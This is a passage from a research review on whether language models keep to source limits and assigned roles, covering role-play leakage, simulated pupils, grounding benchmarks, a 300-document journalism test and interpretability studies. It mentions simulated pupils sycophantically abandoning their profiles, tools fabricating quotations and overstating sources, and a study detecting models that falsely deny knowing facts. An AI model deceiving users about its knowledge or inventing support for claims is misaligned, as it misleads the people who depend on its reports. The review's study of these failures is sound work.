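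Most of the commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never leaked more than 1 point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6. All of them used permitted facts in about 99% of cases, so they were not just refusing to talk. The exception among the six commercial models was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3 points with more reasoning. These results show that some language models can keep such a boundary.

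However, a model that scores well with one prompt format can score badly with another. Gemma 4 31B leaked no unheard speech under one format, but changing only the layout of the scene data raised its leakage score to 62 points, and to 96 on a new set of scenes. The layout change hardly affected Qwen 3.8 27B, but a different description of the character raised its score from 9 to 68. When Zhang changed four features of the prompt together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models stayed at or below 1. A test of a role therefore has to use the exact prompt the user intends to run.

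### Why a boundary is easier to state than to keep

The experiments by Lee, Han and Zhang all support the conclusion that models state a boundary better than they act within it, but the size of the gap varies widely. In *CHARM*, Qwen 3 8B kept to boundaries nearly as well as it recognised them, and most of the commercial models in Zhang's study did both almost perfectly.

Part of the gap comes from how easy it is to state a boundary. In *CHARM*, the right answer to every boundary question was no, so a model that always answered no would get full marks. In the twin experiment, the prompt had just stated that the person had never heard of the item, so a denial shows only that the model can repeat that statement.

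A question about chess teachers doesn't mention the boundary, just as the question about the Tokyo Olympics didn't mention the pandemic. That would explain why performance improved so much when a note or an earlier question mentioned the boundary just before the model answered. But while a character who doesn't know who taught Beth Harmon can decline to answer, the uninformed shopper has to give a number, and reminding the model that the shopper knows nothing doesn't tell it what number someone that uninformed would give.

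The same applies to labels. If the political scientist told the model to play a coder who has never heard of Extinction Rebellion, and the model then denied knowing the group, that would not show that the role had worked. She would still need to replace the group's name.

### Simulated pupils

A model that plays a pupil has to suppress skills as well as facts, which is difficult. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reports that most of one model's simulated participants answered all ten general knowledge questions exactly right, including how many bones an adult has. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox and proposes specifying which concepts and strategies the simulated learner can use.

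*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) included the human baseline that the twin experiment lacked, comparing models with Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 on reading tests. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, even though the prompt said the pupil might make mistakes.

The researchers then told two of the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two-thirds of the questions right. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The role lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score to within about 7 percentage points of the pupils' average, but the model often failed on different questions from the pupils. The correlation between its success rates and the pupils' was 0.34, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

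When simulated pupils are used to train teachers, the kind of mistake they make matters more than their score. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), models played pupils who had given a wrong answer because of a particular misconception. A simulated teacher then addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. A realistic pupil should usually correct the answer only in the first case. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91%, 89% and 73% of the time in the three cases, respectively, and Qwen 3 4B did so 94%, 93% and 92% of the time. Apparently, any sign of disapproval was enough for the models to solve the problem themselves. However, the prompt gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had little basis for judging which feedback should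 work.

The simulated pupils in Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, had much more detailed instructions. One of them, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. According to his profile, he does not understand borrowing and does not learn it during the conversation. If a teacher asks how many apples remain when she takes 30 from 325, he should answer 315. In one conversation, the model gave the correct answer, 295, instead.

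Xu and colleagues analysed 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers. Human annotators had found 488 violations of the pupils' profiles. The researchers sorted these by whether the pupil knew too much about the task, was too aware of its own errors or learned when it shouldn't, or knew too little.

| Task | Violations | Too much task knowledge (%) | Too much self-awareness or learning (%) |
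|---|---|---|---|
| Adding small numbers | 181 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Subtraction with borrowing | 251 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Identifying a mystery substance | 56 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

The researchers conclude that violations tend towards excess competence in all three tasks. But in the addition task, the two categories together make up less than half of the violations. The counts also don't measure how often simulated pupils know too much in general, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least one violation.

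They then took cases in which a pupil had shown too much competence and asked five model configurations the teacher's question again, giving them different amounts of the earlier conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which simulated the original pupils in these two tasks, violated the profile again.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction (%) | Mystery substance (%) |
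|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only essential context | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| Original conversation, in the system message | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| Original conversation, as separate messages | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| New conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

Some of this increase is expected, because the researchers chose cases where the same model had already failed in the same conversation. But four of the five configurations did best when the question came alone, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. A long conversation gives the teacher more chances to push the pupil towards the right method, and earlier slips in the transcript may make later ones more likely. Testing a simulated pupil with single questions could therefore make it look more reliable than it would be in a lesson.

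More capable models generally broke the profiles less often. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort did slightly better on isolated questions than it did without reasoning, but slightly worse in conversations. Small differences like these are uncertain because language models judged most of the replies. When people reviewed about 200 verdicts on which at least three of the four judges had agreed, they accepted only 81%.

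## Benchmarks and field tests of answering from documents

People tell a language model to answer only from an ordinary document, such as a contract or a medical study, far more often than they ask it to simulate a pupil or work with an invented product. Such a document contains no planted error to show what the model relied on, but researchers can still check whether the document supports each claim in the answer. They have done this for thousands of documents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and one team has tried it on the sort of file a journalist might work from.

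### Long answers from a single document

Every task in Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark requires the model to answer only from the supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,719 examples, 859 of them private. Each consists of a document from the web, a request about it, and a system instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context". The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. About half concern medicine or law, and the rest technology, finance or retail.

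The researchers left out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics, complex reasoning or an interpretation of the author's intent. This makes the answers easier to check, but it also removes the tasks for which a source limit is hardest to define. They would probably have left out a request to decide whether a silent group outside a bank made a demand.

Judge models score the answers in two stages. They first reject answers that don't address the request. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be fully supported by the document, but it is useless to someone who asked for the main reasons. The judges then check each remaining answer against the document. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, although some sentences, such as greetings, need no support.

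Because one claim is enough, a model can have a low score even if nearly everything it writes is grounded. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being unsupported. The probability that the answer passes is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a third of such answers would fail. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes the calculation only a rough guide.

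*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) has the latest full set of scores. It covers 15 models, all now at least a year old, and the table shows ten of them. The last column gives each model's accuracy on a separate set of difficult factual questions, which it had to answer from memory.

| Model | Grounded answers (%) | Correct from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
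| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that remember more facts were not generally worse at keeping to the document. The correlation between the two columns is about +0.3 across all 15 models, which is weak for so small a group. But more capable models may be better at both tasks, which could hide a tendency for remembered facts to interfere with keeping to the document.

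### How the judges affect the scores

The December 2025 scores are from version 2 of the benchmark, which has the same examples as version 1 but different judges and a slightly different judging prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared judges on 320 answers that people had rated. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that people rated 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and can be used to calculate how many of each kind a judge got wrong.

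| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) | All answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 58 | 3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 48 | 29 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 49 | 54 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 35 | 42 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 22 | 69 | 64.1 |

For the same answers, the three old judges give an average score of 86%, the two new ones give 70%, and the human ratings give 79%. The new judges catch more ungrounded answers, but they also reject more good ones, so a version 2 score may make a model look worse than it is.

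Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the benchmark, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. Both look like version 1 scores. A reader who compared them with version 2 scores might conclude that Google's models had become much less reliable, when most of the difference could come from the judges.

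Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also judge their own answers in version 2, and they rank second and third. Models tend to favour their own writing, so the benchmark averages scores from more than one judge. The low scores of GPT-5.1 and o3 don't suggest that GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models in general.

### Summaries under an explicit source limit

Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, runs a leaderboard with a stricter prompt. The model must write a concise summary of a passage using only the information in it. The prompt includes the lines "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must be no longer than a fifth of the original. If the content is missing or insufficient, the model must reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise the text.

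The version that Vectara launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some are simple news stories, while others are as dense as a technical manual for a processor. Vectara's own detector, a model called HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1 for consistency with its article. The leaderboard reports

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{summaries scoring below 0.5}}{\text{articles the model summarised}}$$

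and lists separately how often each model produced a summary at all. Without that second figure, a model could improve its error rate by refusing the hard articles.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length.

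If the detector is roughly right, these rates show how often a summary contains something unsupported even though the prompt explicitly forbids it. They also show that a powerful model is not necessarily safer for this task. Vectara lists several of the models with high rates as "thinking" models, which may be more inclined to draw conclusions that the passage doesn't state. The prompt forbids inference as well as internal knowledge, so a sensible deduction could count as an error even if every fact behind it came from the passage.

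Vectara has a commercial interest in the problem, and its announcement ends by recommending its own detector and correction tool to readers who want fewer errors. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the articles are private and Vectara supplies the detector.

### Correct facts that detectors let through

The most useful criticism of HHEM comes largely from Vectara's own staff. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared HHEM and other detectors with human labels on four collections. On whole summaries, HHEM's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They tested the freely available version used for the previous leaderboard. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may well be better.

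Even a fairly good detector can distort a low error rate. If $t$ is the true share of faulty summaries, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$$r = ts + (1 - t)f$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a model's summaries are faulty, and that the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reported rate would be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%, and most of the flagged summaries would be sound. A reported rate of 13% could therefore correspond to a much lower true rate. If the detector instead raised few false alarms and missed many errors, the true rate would be higher than the reported one.

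Tamber and colleagues propose a replacement called FaithJudge. It gives a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, other summaries of the same article with human notes on their errors, then has it assess a new summary. They tested it on FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries of 75 articles from Vectara's earlier leaderboard. The articles were chosen because detectors disagreed on them, so the summaries are unusually hard to judge. The table groups the summaries by human label.

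| Human label | Summaries | Passed by FaithJudge | Share passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 176 | 87 |
| Unwanted: contradicted or unsupported | 396 | 74 | 19 |
| Questionable: hard to classify | 67 | 29 | 43 |
| Benign: true of the world, absent from the article | 84 | 50 | 60 |

The last row matters most for excluding outside knowledge. FaithJudge let through 60% of these summaries even though they contain additions. When the researchers gave it "benign" as a separate option, it applied that label to only 10 of the 84. The judge's training data presumably included many of the same facts as the summarizing model's, so the judge may miss added facts.

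People also disagree more about these cases than about plain errors, and Tamber and colleagues excluded both the benign and the questionable summaries when they calculated accuracy. FaithJudge's headline balanced accuracy of 84% therefore measures how well it separates clearly faulty summaries from clean ones. It is an improvement for that purpose, but the figure leaves out some of the cases that matter to an auditor who needs every statement to come from the file.

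The choice of detector affects rankings too. FaithBench covers ten models, which form 45 pairs. The old leaderboard ordered 16 of these pairs differently from a ranking based on all the human labels, while FaithJudge ordered 6 differently.

### A reporting task with 300 documents

Benchmarks give a model one document at a time. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools on a collection the size of a small journalistic investigation. It held 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked the tools five questions in July and August 2025, using samples of 10 and 100 documents as well as the full set.

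ChatGPT, running GPT-5, accepted at most 100 uploaded files and retrieved passages from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. Google's NotebookLM retrieved passages and attached citations to its answers.

One of the researchers checked every response sentence by sentence. Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM. The paper is inconsistent about which of ChatGPT and Gemini gave 15 responses and which gave 10, but the rate is 40% either way.

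NotebookLM's advantage is plausible but uncertain. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would have two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time. The tools also use different models and handle documents differently, so the test can't show that the citations made the difference. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional.

More specific questions did not prevent errors. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, while the narrowest asked for arguments from one court case, point by point, with testimonies and page numbers. A question in between asked the tools to compare the Supreme Court's ruling with a *Washington Post* article, and every sample included both documents. ChatGPT and Gemini made unsupported statements when answering it at every sample size, while NotebookLM handled it more reliably. Perhaps the question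 was difficult because comparison invites interpretation, rather than because of how specific it was. The paper gives no separate error rate for each question.

Most of the errors were overstatements. A tool would describe an article as written for a general audience, or a filing as intended for legal practitioners, without support in the text. In other cases it dropped the attribution, for example by presenting a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". They also found several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion applies to most of the errors but not all.

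Overstatements like these are easy to miss because every name and date may be right. A faulty response from Gemini contained four unsupported statements on average, compared with three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The researchers rated half of the unsupported statements as moderate in severity and another 14% as alarming.

None of the five questions told the tools to use only the documents. The 30% rate therefore describes ordinary use of document tools, with whatever restrictions their makers built in. Adding that instruction might have reduced errors, but this test can't show by how much.

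### Unsupported claims and outside knowledge

An unsupported claim doesn't always come from outside knowledge. A model summarising a news report about residents who gathered outside the town hall to demand that the council drop a planned incinerator might make three different errors. It might say that three hundred people attended, a figure it learned from other coverage. It might misread the demand as a decision and say that the council dropped the plan. Or it might overgeneralise from one crowd and say that the whole town opposes the incinerator. A detector should flag all three claims, but only the attendance figure comes from outside knowledge.

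The errors in the TikTok test have similarly mixed origins. Turning a senator's opinion into a fact takes no outside knowledge, since the model only has to leave out who said it. Describing a filing as meant for legal practitioners probably draws on outside knowledge, because the model has learned who reads court filings. One of the worst errors is harder to classify. ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as a reciprocal response to Chinese policy, although that claim does not appear in the document it cited. The model could have learned the argument in training, picked it up from another document in the collection, or produced it as a plausible-sounding explanation.

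In FaithBench, 84 of the 547 summaries with some kind of problem (15%) had only the benign label, meaning that the added information was true. The share with some outside knowledge is probably higher, because each summary took its most serious label. A summary with both a true addition and a contradiction counted as unwanted, and so would one that added a false belief from training. The labels don't show how much higher the share is, and the articles were not typical, so 15% is only a rough guide.

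Leakage can also occur without producing an unsupported claim, because a sentence can come from the model's memory even when the document supports it, as in the CoPE tests. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on the benchmark's documents. Such leakage doesn't harm a user who only needs correct statements about the document, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model would follow a document that contradicted its memory.

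With a perfect detector, the share of answers containing an override or an addition could be no higher than the error rate, because the source supports neither. The error rate would not limit silent influence, since a summary can contain only supported claims and still dwell on facts that seemed important because of the model's outside knowledge. In the protest task, the whole answer may be a single label, so there may be no claim to check.

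None of these tests runs the same task with and without a source limit, so none measures the limit's effect. Without the limit, Vectara's 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro might have been 14% or 40%. FACTS Grounding varies the wording of its instructions, but each wording comes with its own document and request, so comparing scores across wordings would not isolate the effect of the wording either.

Tao and colleagues made the missing comparison on a small scale, and Vectara could repeat it with thousands of articles. Vectara's prompt bans inference and internal knowledge in the same rule, so Vectara would have to remove the two bans separately to measure the effect of each.

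## Evidence from inside the model on why instructions only partly work

The experiments so far compare prompts with answers, so they show that a source limit often reduces leakage without ending it, but they don't show why. Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure what happens between the prompt and the answer. Their results suggest that the instruction has an effect inside the model, but that a well-learned fact can still outweigh it.

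### How researchers look inside

A language model processes its prompt in layers, often a few dozen. It represents each token position as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and supply much of what the model learned in training. The model computes its next token from the activations at the last position.

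Researchers can read these activations by converting them into scores for possible next words before the last layer has finished, which shows which answer is ahead at that point. The method can mislead, especially in early layers. They can also switch off a component by setting its output to zero, or copy activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another. A fourth technique, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations:

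$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position, $v$ is a list of the same length, and $\alpha$ sets how far $h$ moves in the direction of $v$.

Reading a model's internal activations can show that information is present, but the model may not use it. Switching off or steering those activations can show that they are able to change the answer, but this doesn't prove that the unaltered model relies on them to answer.

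### Copying and recall

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traced how two early models processed prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" In the first layers, feed-forward blocks added related information to the words. Information about the question then reached the last position in the prompt. In later layers, some attention heads, called context heads, brought in "Rome" from the text, while others, called memory heads, brought in "Paris" from what the model had learned. Across eight models, switching off selected context heads raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off selected memory heads raised the share of text answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

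Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small the text "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The scores of both words rose through the layers, and the false word's score became the higher of the two after the fifth of 12 layers. The two attention heads that contributed most to the true answer worked mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied one attention value in each of these heads by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A model can therefore switch to an answer from memory because it copies less strongly from the prompt, even if its recall is no stronger.

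*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) replicated the main findings but narrowed them. In almost half of the original GPT-2 prompts, the true word wasn't the model's first choice even without the false statement. With those prompts removed, GPT-2 still gave the true answer only 5% of the time. But when the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the figure rose to about 50%, which means that much of the copying came from GPT-2 continuing a repeated sentence. Replacing "Redefine" with "Verify", "Fact Check" or other openings made little difference.

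In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads were much less specialised, and adjusting the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li, Chen and Tong that context heads and memory heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. So the competition between text and memory seems real, but there is probably no fixed set of memory heads that a developer could turn off.

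### A toy example with two scores

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, one from memory with score $m$ and one from the text with score $t$. The probability of the memory answer is

$$P(\text{memory}) = \frac{e^m}{e^m + e^t}$$

Let the text answer always score 3, and let a source limit add 2 to that score. The figures are invented.

| How well the model learned the fact | Memory score | Memory answer, no limit (%) | Memory answer, source limit (%) |
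|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Moderately | 3 | 50 | 12 |
| Very well | 6 | 95 | 73 |

The source limit has the same internal effect in every row. It usually keeps memory from overriding the source for the moderately learned fact, but the model still answers from memory for the well-learned one.

How well an instruction works also depends on the form of the source text. Jin and colleagues also tested a plain instruction to answer from the context. With one-sentence false statements about capitals, it cut the share of answers LLaMA2-7B gave from memory from 46.3% to 3.2%. When GPT-3.5 had rewritten the same kind of statement as a longer document, the share fell only from 95.5% to 92.4%. On questions about official languages, it rose from 18.8% to 25.5%. LLaMA2-7B is an old model and probably followed instructions poorly, but the comparison shows that an instruction that works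 with one kind of source may fail with another.

### A direction for following text or memory

The best evidence that an instruction has an internal effect comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it. Two versions of the prompt differed only in whether they told the model to use only the context or to ignore it. A model got credit only if it answered "London" to the first version and "Paris" to the second.

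The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could reliably answer from either a supplied text or its own knowledge, as instructed. They then ran it with each instruction and copied the output of its attention heads at the last position from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. When the answer came from the text, its probability stayed low until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers to retrieve the answer.

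They then looked for a single direction $u$ at layer 16 that carried this information. They found it by training: they searched for the direction along which swapping values between the two runs best swapped the answers. To use it, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ by hand:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The formula replaces the part of the activations that lies along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$. The model should follow the text when $c = 6$ and rely on its memory when $c = -6$.

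Setting this one value gave the right pair of answers in 83% of cases, compared with 95% for the same model with written instructions. The direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task but got 73% of pairs right, well above its score with written instructions. Versions of the model that did better with written instructions also showed a larger difference along $u$ between the two instructions (correlation 0.908). Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

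The stored fact also remains retrievable. When a prompt tells the model to use only the context, a change to its activations halfway through the layers still restores the answer "Paris".

However, the task offers only two sources and usually lets the model copy its answer. Minder and colleagues also used arithmetic problems with false premises. Models did better when the text stated the false result, as in "(5+1)/2=7", than when it changed only one step, as in "5+1=8". The political scientist's definition is more like the changed step, because it never states the label for a report and the model has to work it out.

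### Whether the unaltered model uses such directions

Steering can push a model further than any prompt would, so *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested how much of a prompt's natural effect depends on the directions used for steering. The prompts varied how authoritative a false claim sounded, rather than the instruction. Qwen 2.5 7B followed claims like "The grass is definitely purple" 90% of the time, but claims presented as unverified rumours only 14% of the time.

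The researchers estimated a direction for authority from claims that agreed with the model's memory. They then tested claims that conflicted with its memory, swapping the values along that direction between confident and doubtful versions of a prompt at eight layers. This narrowed the difference in behaviour by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions had almost no effect. If the swap had fully exchanged the behaviour of the two versions, the difference would have reversed, which their formula counts as 200%, so each swap moved the answers only about 15% to 34% of the way on average. This is good evidence both that the unaltered models use these directions and that much of the effect does not depend on them.

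The directions also transferred poorly between topics. A direction learned from questions about colours narrowed the difference on questions about materials by 9%, compared with 57% for one learned from questions about materials. In another test, with countries and American states, the researchers could read a claim's authority from the activations almost perfectly, but changing how that authority was represented at any single layer hardly affected the answers.

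Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, report much broader transfer. They averaged a model's activations on questions alone, did the same for those questions with a contradictory passage added, and used the difference between the two averages as their steering direction. Steering along it improved results on tasks with retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules, but control was only partial even on simple conflicts. The table gives percentages for questions whose passages contain swapped names.

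| Model | Text answers, unaltered | Text answers, steered to text | Memory answers, unaltered | Memory answers, steered to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 55.5 | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7 | 56.0 | 46.5 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 65.4 | 32.8 | 80.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 59.0 |

After steering the activations towards the text, more than a third of each model's answers still did not follow the text alone. For Llama, stronger evidence in the prompt worked better than steering. Without steering, its text answers rose from 49.4% at the lowest of four levels of evidence to 73.5% at the highest, where steering added only 1.3 points.

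### When suppression comes too late

In the toy example, text and memory compete only at the end. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that the text can also weaken recall earlier. They prompted models that accept both text and images with a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the building either by name or with a picture.

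In many of the tests, models answered from memory much more often when the prompt showed a picture. Gemma 3 12B gave a building's true country in 2.2% of cases when the prompt named the building and in 83.0% when it showed a picture. But the larger Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference on the same questions, and Ministral 3 8B answered 88.8% of them from memory even when the prompt named the building.

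To find the cause, the researchers blocked attention from the building's name to the false statement, and the models answered from memory much more often. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from the normal run removed most of this increase. So with a name, attention to the text normally suppresses the feed-forward blocks that would supply the stored fact. A picture takes more layers to identify, and by then those blocks have already run. When the researchers fed the picture's late-layer activations back into the first layer, making the identification available earlier, the rate of answers from memory fell towards the rate for names.

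The prompt told the models to use both the context and their own knowledge, so the study shows their default behaviour, not the effect of a source limit. It also suggests that the timing of suppression matters as well as its strength. A news report can describe an organisation without naming it, but the experiment doesn't show whether a written description like this delays suppression as a picture does.

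### How training data set the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people so they could change one property of the training text at a time and then test the models with altered biographies.

When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to use a text in the prompt. When documents repeated the facts in other words, the models learned both skills, and if the text contradicted their memory, they consistently followed the text, however well they knew the fact. When the researchers made 1% of the facts in each document's opening paragraph false, the models shifted towards memory as training went on. Once a model's recall is more accurate than the text, relying on memory predicts the next word better than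 copying does.

When the training data contained 1% errors and mentioned every person equally often, the models correctly answered 31.5% of questions about unfamiliar people from a supplied text. When some people appeared far more often than others, as in real text, the figure was 84.0%. The models then came to rely more on memory than on the text for the most common 5% of people, but kept following the text for the rarest 5%. Because the researchers controlled the data, this is causal evidence that frequency affects whether a model uses its memory or the text, at least in a model with eight layers. This would fit the larger gaps for famous names in grading and for politics in forecasting.

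### An explanation of partial success

Together, these studies suggest that an instruction to use only certain sources changes how much the model relies on the supplied text but leaves its stored knowledge intact. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this explanation than for others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An instruction changes activations that affect which source the answer follows | Shown for simple facts by Minder and colleagues |
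| The stored fact remains available despite the instruction | Shown in the same experiments |
| Facts that are common in the training text are harder to displace | Shown by Kim and colleagues in small models |
| A source limit fails when its effect is smaller than the learned answer's advantage | Inferred |
| Training for correct and helpful answers keeps that effect small | Inferred |

The fourth step fits the effect of model confidence reported in *ClashEval*. But some failures could have other causes, such as a misread passage or an instruction that barely affects the model. A direct test would apply the same source limit to many questions and measure, for each, the shift along Minder and colleagues' direction and the strength of the learned answer. If the explanation is right, the two measurements together should predict which questions produce an override.

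The fifth step is the weakest. Developers reward answers that people or other models judge correct and helpful, and most sources agree with well-known facts, so relying on memory rarely lowers a model's reward. When a source contains an error, it may even raise the reward. Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar result, but they produced it by changing the text the models learned from rather than by rewarding answers. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which discourages relying on memory when the instruction is to use only the sources. Most of the commercial models in Zhang's role-play scenes hardly ever revealed the hidden fact, so partial obedience is not inherent to language models, at least for facts in the prompt.

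### Whether naming the forbidden content backfires

Telling a model to "ignore what you know about Extinction Rebellion", instead of setting a general limit, may make that knowledge more active. Jin and colleagues found that the last position draws the stored fact partly from the place where the prompt mentions the subject, so another mention gives the model another place to draw it from. Naming a forbidden answer may be riskier still, because the model can then copy it. When Kortukov and colleagues added a model's own wrong answer to a document as unrelated text, the model repeated that answer more often.

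None of these experiments included a ban that names its target, so the worry is only an inference. The effect could also go the other way, since a named target may be easier to suppress than "outside knowledge" in general. A test would need to compare a general ban, a ban that names the subject, and a neutral sentence that mentions the subject just as often. Without the neutral sentence, the test couldn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the extra mention.

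### From single facts to judgements

Most of this work uses open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of the leading commercial models. The tests usually pair one answer stored in the model with one false answer in the text and call for a reply of a few words, which makes it easy to trace how one answer overrides the other.

*The Geometry of Lies* comes a little closer to the case of the shopper who should never have heard of a product. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) wrote the same denial of knowledge into a model's replies to questions it could answer and to questions nobody could. They built a direction from the difference in activations and tested it on real denials with identical wording. The direction separated false denials from honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. This suggests that a model's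 activations can still reflect what it knows when its reply denies knowing it. However, the questions also differed, and the study tested lie detection, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge would have affected a rating.

Silent influence is harder to trace because there may be no pair of competing answers. When the name Extinction Rebellion shifts a borderline report towards PROTEST, the definition and the model's knowledge of the group both contribute to the score of the same word. Researchers could replace the name with an invented one, record how the activations change, and copy the differences back layer by layer to see which ones change the label. The studies here did this kind of work for capitals, colours and company names, but not for a judgement that applies a definition.

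## What other measures add, and how to test a constraint on a given task

Several measures against leakage of outside knowledge don't depend on the model following an instruction. They remove the cue for it from the prompt, change how the model's scores are turned into words, reject unsupported answers afterwards, or keep the facts out of the training data. A source limit takes almost no effort to add, so the most useful studies compare one of these measures with a prompt alone.

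### Masking names and labels

Masking replaces names with placeholders, so the text no longer contains the cue for what the model learned. In the protest task, "Extinction Rebellion" would become "Organisation 1" throughout the report, and a program could restore the name afterwards.

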